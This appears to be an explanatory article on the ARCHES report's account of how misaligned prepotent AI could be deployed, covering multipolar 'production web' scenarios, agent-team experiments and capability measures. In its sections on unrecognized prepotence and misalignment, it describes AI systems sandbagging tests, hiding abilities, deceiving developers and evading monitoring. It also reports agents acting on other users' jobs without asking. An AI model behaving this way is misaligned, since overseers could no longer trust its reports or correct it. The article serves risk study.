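# Five ways misaligned prepotent AI could be deployed: the Tier 1 risk types of the ARCHES report

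## What is misaligned prepotent AI, and how does ARCHES sort the ways it could be deployed?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), is a report on how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction and which kinds of technical research might make that less likely. Andrew Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger worked at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. Most of the report covers 29 research directions, but it first defines terms for the danger and classifies the mistakes that could cause it.

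Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction at length, and they did not try to persuade anyone that extinction is likely. Their scenarios describe things that could happen and should not, without giving probabilities. Their one rough calculation is for natural extinction. Humans have survived the last hundred centuries, and Laplace's rule of succession gives an event never seen in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. That puts the chance of natural extinction in the next century at 1/102, or about 1%. They conclude that if humans do go extinct that soon, human activity will almost certainly have triggered it.

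In 2020 Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems of the day posed no existential risk because their abilities and range of uses were too limited. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). He still called current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). The two judgments of existing systems are therefore close, but Critch and Krueger considered a century, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

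### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete with each other, as may the people who built them. The definition covers a single chatbot as well as all the trading software on a stock exchange taken together.

A system or technology is *prepotent* if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation. This must hold even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Changing the transformation's form does not count as stopping it.

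The proviso about agreement sets a high bar, because people often fail to agree to stop things they could stop together. If the world's governments could jointly shut down an AI-run industry but never do, that industry is not prepotent under this definition, however much harm it causes.

The first condition alone roughly matches *transformative AI*, a term from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. Worries of this kind more often start from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger accept that a superintelligence could plausibly threaten human survival, but think a system with only some of its abilities could too. They also note that Bostrom's reasons for thinking a superintelligence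 would be unstoppable seem to assume that it is something like a rational agent, an assumption they wanted to rely on as little as possible.

In *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations...”* (2020), CHAI described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence, likely to arrive sooner, and enough to pose a "substantial (arguably inevitable)" existential threat. This wording is stronger than anything in the report's own statement of its aims. It makes most sense as a conditional claim that prepotent AI would pose this threat once it exists.

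*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on the report, raises the question of whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent makes sense. It does under the definitions, because superintelligence concerns intellectual ability, while prepotence concerns what would follow from deployment. A brilliant system that answers chemistry questions in a building where its owners can cut the power might be superintelligent without being prepotent, though Bostrom doubts it would stay that way.

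In place of all-round intelligence, Critch and Krueger name three capabilities, any of which might be enough:

- *Technological autonomy* is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research. Such a system might build prepotent AI, or become prepotent itself by expanding its work in the physical world until humans could no more contend with it than wild animals can with human industry.
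- *Replication speed* is the ability to self-copy and use up the Earth's resources before civilization can respond. The comparison is with a virus that destroys a large organism as a side effect of taking its cells apart for materials. The virus is not cleverer than its host and has one narrow problem to solve, the immune system.
- *Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or by degrees. The precedent they offer is the Holocaust, which one man's words did much to bring about.

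These do not equally support the claim that a system well short of superintelligence could be prepotent. Technological autonomy requires so much capability that most people would call a system that had it superintelligent, or nearly so. The case for replication speed is partly true by definition, since anything that copies itself too fast for people to intervene is already unstoppable. The claim therefore rests mainly on the virus and the demagogue, and the demagogue is an imperfect precedent because other humans stopped him.

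### Why "misaligned" means unsurvivable

An AI system is usually called *aligned* when it behaves in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The idea is harder to apply to humanity as a whole. In a September 2020 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch gave the example of many people using many AI systems, with some of the people growing poor very fast while others grow rich. The systems are aligned with some of these people, but whether they count as aligned overall is open to long debate. Critch's point, quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, was that one can ask whether AI led to human extinction without having that debate first.

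Critch and Krueger therefore define *misaligned prepotent AI* (MPAI) as prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions that the human species cannot survive. They also call it *unsurvivable AI*. The two terms cover the same systems because ARCHES counts any AI that would make the Earth unsurvivable as prepotent.

Bostrom counts some futures with human survivors as existential risks, such as one in which civilization stagnates forever. ARCHES leaves these out of its definition to avoid arguing over how bad a future has to be to count. This makes its use of "misaligned" somewhat narrower than the ordinary one. A prepotent system that kept a small human population alive in an enclosure would not count as misaligned, though hardly anyone would call it aligned.

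The definition also excludes AI that might lead people to die out along a path where they could have turned back at every point but never did. For example, birth rates might dwindle to nothing in a world of artificial companions. ARCHES calls such AI *extinctive* and sets it aside, while conceding that it may matter a great deal. The report also leaves open what it takes for a system to "bring about" unsurvivable conditions. If system A builds system B, and B ruins the Earth, it is unclear whether A brought that about, and anyone who wants to certify A as safe will need to settle this.

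### Deployment events

An *MPAI deployment event* occurs when MPAI is deployed or when AI already in use becomes MPAI. Critch and Krueger use one term for both because the loss of control that follows may be much the same. They define transformative and prepotent deployment events in the same way.

Since all MPAI is prepotent and all prepotent AI is transformative, the three events can only come in one order:

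*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(MPAI)

After the first moment, the Earth will change enormously, but people may be able to halt or undo the change. After the second, they cannot halt or undo it, though they may still have some influence over it. After the third, they can no longer prevent their own extinction. Any two of these moments may coincide, and all three would if a laboratory released a system that was already MPAI. They could also be years apart. The third need not look like a catastrophe, because the deaths could come so much later that people living through the event would notice nothing unusual.

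### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger's first reason for expecting unstoppable change to be deadly is that humans can survive only in certain physical conditions. People need oxygen, liquid water and complex digestible food. They also need temperature, air pressure and radiation to stay within narrow limits, and very few poisons in what they breathe and drink. Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where humans can survive only as long as machines keep conditions safe for them.

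A prepotent system, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale and nobody can stop it. The early changes may do no harm, but many kinds of change, if they keep compounding, eventually violate one of the conditions for human life. Each particular way this could happen is unlikely, but there are a great many ways and one is enough. If people deploy a prepotent system with no effort to make it safe, it will therefore probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

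A toy calculation, with numbers that are not from ARCHES, illustrates the last step. Suppose survival depends on twenty conditions and the transformation has a one-in-ten chance of breaking each, independently of the rest. The chance that all twenty hold is 0.9^20, or about 12%. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. A system that keeps the air breathable because someone designed it to look after people will probably keep the water drinkable too. If all twenty conditions held or failed together, the chance of survival would be 90%.

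The argument's central comparison has the same difficulty. Critch and Krueger liken an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly kill any human set down on it. But developers build AI systems for human purposes and discard many that behave badly. Critch and Krueger recognize this, so their conclusion covers only the case of no safety effort. They write that the real risk depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, which depends on how much coordinated work people put into safety. They decline to estimate how much work would be enough.

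So the argument establishes what to expect by default, but not how likely a careful team would be to avoid it. It does give some reason to doubt that good intentions are enough. Human activity has already changed the Earth in ways that could destroy our species as a side effect, even though the people responsible wanted to live.

Critch and Krueger contrast two bodies of research on whether careful management can prevent accidents. Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of normal accidents implies that people should expect catastrophic failures by default in complex, tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. The literature on high-reliability organizations suggests that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident if they manage them well. But decades of safe operation are weak evidence about a system that would have to stay safe indefinitely. An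 operation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year has a 95% chance of getting through fifty years but only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand.

ARCHES then asks, but does not answer, why anyone should build prepotent AI when people could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent. Critch was blunter in the interview, saying that human frailty "implies don't make prepotent AI," as quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. Critch argued that if people lose control of the knobs, the knobs may end up set wrong. A system could conceivably look after people without letting them control it, but Critch would rather people kept control. The advice is sensible, but it only helps developers who know they are building prepotent AI and can get everyone else to hold back too.

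### Delegation, and who the developers are

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as *delegation*, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. Their labels give the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. In *single/single* delegation, one stakeholder delegates to one system, and a company can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough. In *multi/multi* delegation, many stakeholders delegate to many systems. Single/multi delegation involves one stakeholder and many systems, and multi/single involves many stakeholders and one system.

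Most technical research on catastrophic risk up to 2020 dealt with single/single delegation, but ARCHES doubts that a powerful system would stay in that arrangement for long. Outsiders will want some control over it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it or sell copies for profit, and rival groups will try to reproduce what it can do.

ARCHES gives evidence both for and against the idea that people could manage the resulting crowd without new technical tools. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing algorithmic trading systems produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The report makes no prediction, but recommends preparing for multi/multi delegation. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, however, Critch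 thinks extinction is more likely to come from externalities, which are costs that fall on everybody else, as pollution does, than from a failure to align an individual system.

### The decision tree

Critch and Krueger were writing for AI developers, so they sort deployments of misaligned prepotent AI by the developers' part in them: whether a single team was responsible, what that team recognized beforehand, and what it permitted. They use a decision tree, a list of questions in fixed order that starts with one about how many teams were involved. The first "yes" settles the type.

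1. Did no single team have primary responsibility for developing the MPAI? If so, the event is Type 1a, *uncoordinated MPAI development*.
2. Did the team fail to recognize that the technology was prepotent or would become so, before it was both in use and prepotent? If so, Type 1b, *unrecognized prepotence*.
3. Did the team fail to recognize that the technology was misaligned or would become so, before it was both in use and misaligned? If so, Type 1c, *unrecognized misalignment*.
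4. Did the deployment event happen without the team's voluntary permission? If so, Type 1d, *involuntary MPAI deployment*.
5. Did the team permit it? This is all that remains, and the event is Type 1e, *voluntary MPAI deployment*.

A team that foresaw neither the prepotence nor the misalignment of its system belongs under 1b, because the question about prepotence comes before the one about misalignment. The tree is exhaustive, since the last type covers every case the first four leave out, but cases of the same type may have little in common. Timing also matters in the second and third questions. A team may deploy a harmless system that becomes prepotent years later, and the event falls outside 1b if the team foresaw the change.

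All five types belong to *Tier 1*, one causal step from unsurvivable conditions. *Tier 2*, a step further back, covers social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely. ARCHES lists four, without claiming that the list is complete. An *unsafe development race* tempts rival teams to take effort away from safety, which mainly raises the risk of 1a, 1b and 1c. Hurried security also makes 1d more likely, and a military or terrorist group that feared losing might deploy its system on purpose, which is 1e. This is the only condition with a stated link to all five types. *Economic displacement of humans* leaves most people with no economic power to bid for their species' survival, and it raises the risk of 1a through a machine economy that no single team built. *Human enfeeblement* is physical or mental decline caused by AI assistance or interference. It raises the risk of 1a through 1d because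 it could leave people mishandling dangerous technology from earlier generations. *Discourse impairment* occurs when false alarms, party politics, secrecy about hazardous information or an air of science fiction keep people from discussing extinction risk properly. ARCHES names no particular Tier 1 type when discussing this condition, but says it harms the judgment of groups making decisions and of individuals who would have learned from the conversation.

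## How could it arise with no single team responsible?

Critch and Krueger give an example of type 1a, uncoordinated MPAI development. Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages an online platform for machine-learning development. The system lacks some key cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. At about the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent.

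Nobody set out to build the resulting system, so nobody has worked on making it safe. If Group A did any testing, it tested a weaker system. The human fragility argument therefore applies almost fully, and humanity probably could not survive the resulting system.

Some people in each group might foresee the danger and carry on anyway because their own group benefits. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, which countries keep producing for local economic reasons despite the dangerous combined effect. The comparison captures the motives well, but emissions add up slowly and scientists can measure the total, while Group B's release creates the danger all at once, and Group B may never have heard of Group A. No country can stop climate change alone, but either group could have prevented the outcome by holding back, at least until someone else published a similar algorithm.

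ARCHES proposes that people assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination, carefully enough that developers respect the results. Otherwise the world could accumulate "AI pollution" that eventually turns into MPAI. A thousand public components make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so assessors would have to guess which combinations matter. A group may also still want to publish after an assessment shows that publishing is dangerous.

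Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since described a similar route in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. One agent might produce a financial report by having a second agent search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyze the trends, though none of them could do the whole job alone. Agents might also borrow or buy skills from each other, much as Group A's system picks up Group B's algorithm. AGI could emerge suddenly if someone introduced better software for distributing tasks among agents, and people might not recognize it immediately.

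Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. This is more practical than checking every possible combination, but it detects only combinations already in use. Testing agents one at a time would not be enough. In the mathematical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), an operator can tip a population into system-wide coordination just by improving how agents communicate and divide tasks, without changing the agents themselves. Neither work shows that the result would be prepotent, since people might still be able to switch off a network that could do every human job.

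### From autonomous companies to the production web

ARCHES describes a second route to type 1a, in which idealistic people set up companies that run themselves, hoping to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Similar companies later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to the others. If some combination of these companies can sustain and expand an economy without humans, people have nothing to trade for influence over it. That economy's resource use and waste would then endanger humans, unless the leading companies coordinated to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for people who contribute nothing to the economy.

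Critch and Krueger say that this loss of leverage could make the machine economy prepotent. But people with nothing to sell can still pass laws, send in the police or cut the power, so the argument needs a further step. Critch (2021) tried to supply that step in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build software assistants for managers, who find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that do not automate fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading with each other and with robotic manufacturers, and eventually form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. The web sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard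 to show in court that anyone has been harmed. When the companies stop using ordinary money, regulators lose track of what they are doing. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too important for meeting basic needs, to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch then varies who does what, but people die out in every version. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A much faster version starts with software organizations negotiating deals in a new digital currency, and early in the second year, factories are building more factories.

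Critch calls what the versions have in common a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin the group. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which rewards faster producers and eliminates slower ones, including humans. Fixing or shutting down one company would not help much, because another would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure as well as give the individual systems better goals.

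The same post describes a "flash war", in which two countries deter each other with automatic retaliation until one country's detection system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. This fits type 1a because ARCHES counts the two countries' systems together as one AI system.

The production web does not always meet the ARCHES standard for prepotence, which depends on what humans could do if they all agreed. In the version with automated banks, governments cannot shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Only the defended facilities and the danger of cutting off supplies count towards prepotence, not the people fighting to protect their suppliers.

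The variations are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because Critch wrote them all and put the same strong pressure into each. A commenter on the post later pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

### Whether aligned companies would do this

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more fundamental objection in the comments. He argued that a company whose AI systems were aligned with its owners would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as its rivals. It would then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. Competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not why the owners never get anything back. If oxygen were running out, aligned systems would work as hard to secure it as they had worked to build factories.

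Christiano also argued that looking after people would cost a company too little to make it uncompetitive. Christiano estimated that if investors save 99% of their income on average, one who saves only 95% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which makes the argument slightly stronger.

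Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and can slip. In the scenario, each company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may get in the way. The owners lose control even though each system follows their instructions.

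Christiano answered that a system is a central example of misalignment if it satisfies its owners at each decision but drifts away from what they really want. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means. The practical question is whether it is easier to build systems that keep doing what their owners want without supervision, or to reach agreements that let every company afford to supervise its systems.

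Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would let things get that far. The United States, its allies and China control most of the relevant industry, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Aligned AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. Shulman thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk.

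The flash war may be harder to dismiss in this way. Another commenter described a version in which each country's systems sincerely try to help but bargain badly, and persuade their leaders to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be given that much authority should be able to forecast the danger. A good adviser probably would, but leaders under pressure could trust a system in war because it had done well at other things.

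### How much the type matters

Critch expects companies to work hard on single/single alignment because they want products that do what customers ask, but nobody is responsible for preventing harm that many parties cause together. In the 2020 interview, Critch compared this to a patient getting a huge medical bill because nobody filled out an authorization form. The patient, the doctor's office and others all share the blame, so the problem persists. In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave at least a 10% chance of involuntary extinction this century through two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a single power taking over the world.

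Krueger did not share this confidence in companies. In response to a discussion of the report, he wrote that economic incentives would not get single/single alignment solved "well-enough, soon enough". He and Critch therefore agreed on the classification but disagreed about which problem most needed outside help.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed both the report and the interview in 2020, estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure to make AI systems try to do what their users want (intent alignment). The estimate assumed no intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future. Shah was inclined to give a similar probability to structural risks, which come from many people and systems interacting. He thought these risks were less dominant than Critch believed, because governments, regulators and national security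 agencies would already be trying to contain them.

Shah also expected most solutions to structural risks to come from governance rather than technical research. Intent alignment seemed easier to make progress on, but structural risks received far less attention, perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much within the effective altruism movement. Shah was unsure which a technically skilled researcher should work on.

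Krueger challenged Shah's trust in institutions by pointing to climate change, and Shah agreed that this counted against such trust. Shah also said that the case for optimism depended on AI not causing a sudden, huge jump in what people can do. That condition matters because institutions' success in coping with slower technologies is little evidence that they could cope with such a jump.

### Losing influence without a takeover

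Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which develops a version of the problem in which the institutions themselves change. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the country's income goes to labor. If AI does the work instead, income no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Companies that insist on human oversight lose ground to companies that do not.

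Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them. This answers Shah and Shulman, who both relied on governments to step in. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that the process could plausibly end in extinction. The process would count as type 1a only if it made the Earth unsurvivable, not if people lost their influence but went on living comfortably.

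Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Responsibility is spread widely, as in type 1a, but the two overlap only partly because an accumulative catastrophe doesn't require any group of AI systems to become unstoppable.

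Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The criticism has some force, and it applies to the production web too. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organize, and argue that economic pressure could undermine the attempt. Resistance may also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that it might bring major social conflict, and ARCHES lists conflict among the things that could leave humanity less able to survive a system already in use.

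### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Recent experiments test whether AI systems that behave well alone can behave worse in a group, which is a small part of this argument. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In the programming experiments, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. One task was to write software that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases, which meant 27 of the 28, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both requirements and had to choose how much safety to give up.

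With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the basic team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

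On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviors, the average advantage of a single agent fell from 24 points to 4. The behaviors explained less on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and authorize one coder to correct anything in the project. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

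Each of these teams had one operator, who could order the manager to appoint a safety lead. In Type 1a, nobody has that authority. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to this situation by giving each user a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings where users compete for something: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a deadline. The study compared these groups of agents with a single coordinator that served every user.

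The coordinator did better in every setting. In the computing budget setting, it achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% even when their agents could talk to each other. Agents in larger teams often waited for someone else to act. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. Some models also shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

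Better rules often helped. In the clinic, telling the Opus 5 teams to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that when such a system arises on its own, there may be nobody to supply a leader or instructions.

A group can also do badly because its members think alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and warned them that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The warning raised the average journey time from 64 minutes to 95, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

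All these experiments show diffused responsibility or poor coordination on a small scale. None shows prepotence, since the researchers could end a run at any time. Poor coordination can even make a group less dangerous, because a machine economy that cannot divide a computing budget is unlikely to overpower humanity. The production web scenario requires companies to cooperate well on production but poorly on keeping people alive. Critch argued that this is plausible because simple goals are easier to bargain over than human values.

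There is some evidence for that combination. Paliskara and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues in which simulated companies staffed by AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. They also mention OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which many agents produced together. But a single company ran all of those agents.

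## How could a single team deploy it, unknowingly, against its will or on purpose?

A single team that builds a system can test it, contain it or abandon it. The four remaining types cover the ways misaligned prepotent AI could still be deployed.

### Unrecognized prepotence

In type 1b, the developers do not realize that nobody will be able to stop what their system does. Critch and Krueger divide this type by timing, and in some cases the system is harmless enough when the team deploys it but becomes prepotent later. The developers may know too little about what it is doing in the world, or they may have the information but ignore it. They may also study the information carefully and still fail to predict what will happen. Better reporting would help developers who lack information or overlook it, but it would not help if nobody knew how to interpret the evidence.

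In other cases the system is already prepotent when the team deploys it. The developers either never checked or got the wrong answer.

A team that misjudges what a system can do will probably misjudge what safety work it needs. Developers might accept some uncertainty about the system's behavior because they plan to switch it off if anything goes wrong. That plan is reasonable for most software, but it fails for a prepotent system, which humanity can't stop once it is deployed. Critch and Krueger therefore expect a system with unrecognized prepotence to be misaligned too, more often than that one oversight alone would suggest. The team based its safety work on false assumptions, and the human fragility argument applies to whatever that work failed to cover.

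A system's behavior may also hide what it can do, even if the system does not plan to hide anything. If developers discard every version that shows a dangerous ability, they keep the versions that lack the ability and those in which the tests failed to reveal it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions have the ability and the tests expose 90 of them. Discarding those 90 is well worth doing, because it cuts the dangerous share from 10% to about 1%. But these tests missed the remaining ten, so repeating them would give false reassurance.

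Planning could produce the same result. A system that can reason about people might learn that developers won't deploy anything that looks too powerful, and that it can pursue its assigned objective in the real world only if deployed. Doing badly on the tests would then serve that objective. Critch and Krueger say one could call this intentional deception, but their account doesn't require the system to have intentions.

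As a remedy, ARCHES proposes a rigorous scientific theory for recognizing when a system is, or might become, prepotent. The theory would have to allow for systems that consistently hide their abilities, so it could not rest on test scores alone.

### The search for a yardstick

No such theory exists yet, and AI companies do not even agree on how to measure general capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers split the text into *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They then take an average:

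log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call the score pretraining loss, because it measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

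Pachocki argues that most of AI's abilities come from getting better at this one task, so a measure of it should reflect general intelligence however a company builds its models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree on a limit and not pass it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

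OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called in a post for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen if one did not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but objected to basing a limit on loss alone. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which rewards teach a model to solve problems, write code and behave well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but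 capability scores of 127 and 149. A third, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) explains.

Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond. They could avoid the limit with almost no downside by adjusting training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

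Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 2 on the same word. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, the first averages 1 per token and the second 0.5. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a fixed limit than they are. Scoring per character would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

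Even a score that everyone trusted would be a poor guide to what a system will be able to do. Pachocki does not know which abilities will come next and admits that "we may not be testing for them today." Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Prepotence also depends on what people could do in response, which no measurement of the model alone can determine.

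Kaplan would also measure how capable models are after all training, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what type 1b requires. The measure of evasion is directly relevant to hidden abilities, but a system that hides its abilities might also hide its ability to evade monitoring.

### Unrecognized misalignment

In type 1c, the developers know or suspect that their system is prepotent. They deploy it to make some permanent improvement to the world, mistakenly believing that it is aligned.

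A team could make this mistake without the system deceiving anyone. ARCHES quotes a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The unsellable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interrupt a machine, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

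A more capable system might also lead its developers to think it is aligned, because they are more likely to deploy a system they trust. The incentive is the same as for hiding an ability. A prepotent system could also start out aligned and become misaligned later, when the team can no longer withdraw it.

This team has at least worked on safety, so the human fragility argument gives no clear idea of how likely the team is to fail. But it has to judge correctly whether its system is safe before deploying it, and so does every other team with a similar system. If ten teams each had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a system that would kill everyone, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40%. Shared methods would make the mistakes less independent, which could lower the figure, but a flaw in those methods could then mislead all ten teams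 together.

Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous scientific discipline that can align powerful systems with human interests and existence. It should also detect misalignment in systems already in use, including those that deceive people about being misaligned. Detection would help most while people can still stop the system. After that, they could at best try to redirect it.

Developers do catch some problems in time. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company needed to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior, and its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The delay is some evidence that a company will hold back a product when it sees a problem, but it is no evidence about problems the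 company missed.

In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects the main current ways of checking alignment to become less reliable and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. If so, developers will find it harder to avoid type 1c just as their systems become more powerful.

### Involuntary deployment

For type 1d, Critch and Krueger describe a well-meaning team that has built a system it suspects is both prepotent and misaligned. The team is running experiments to find out how dangerous the system is and does not intend to deploy it, but the team's security fails.

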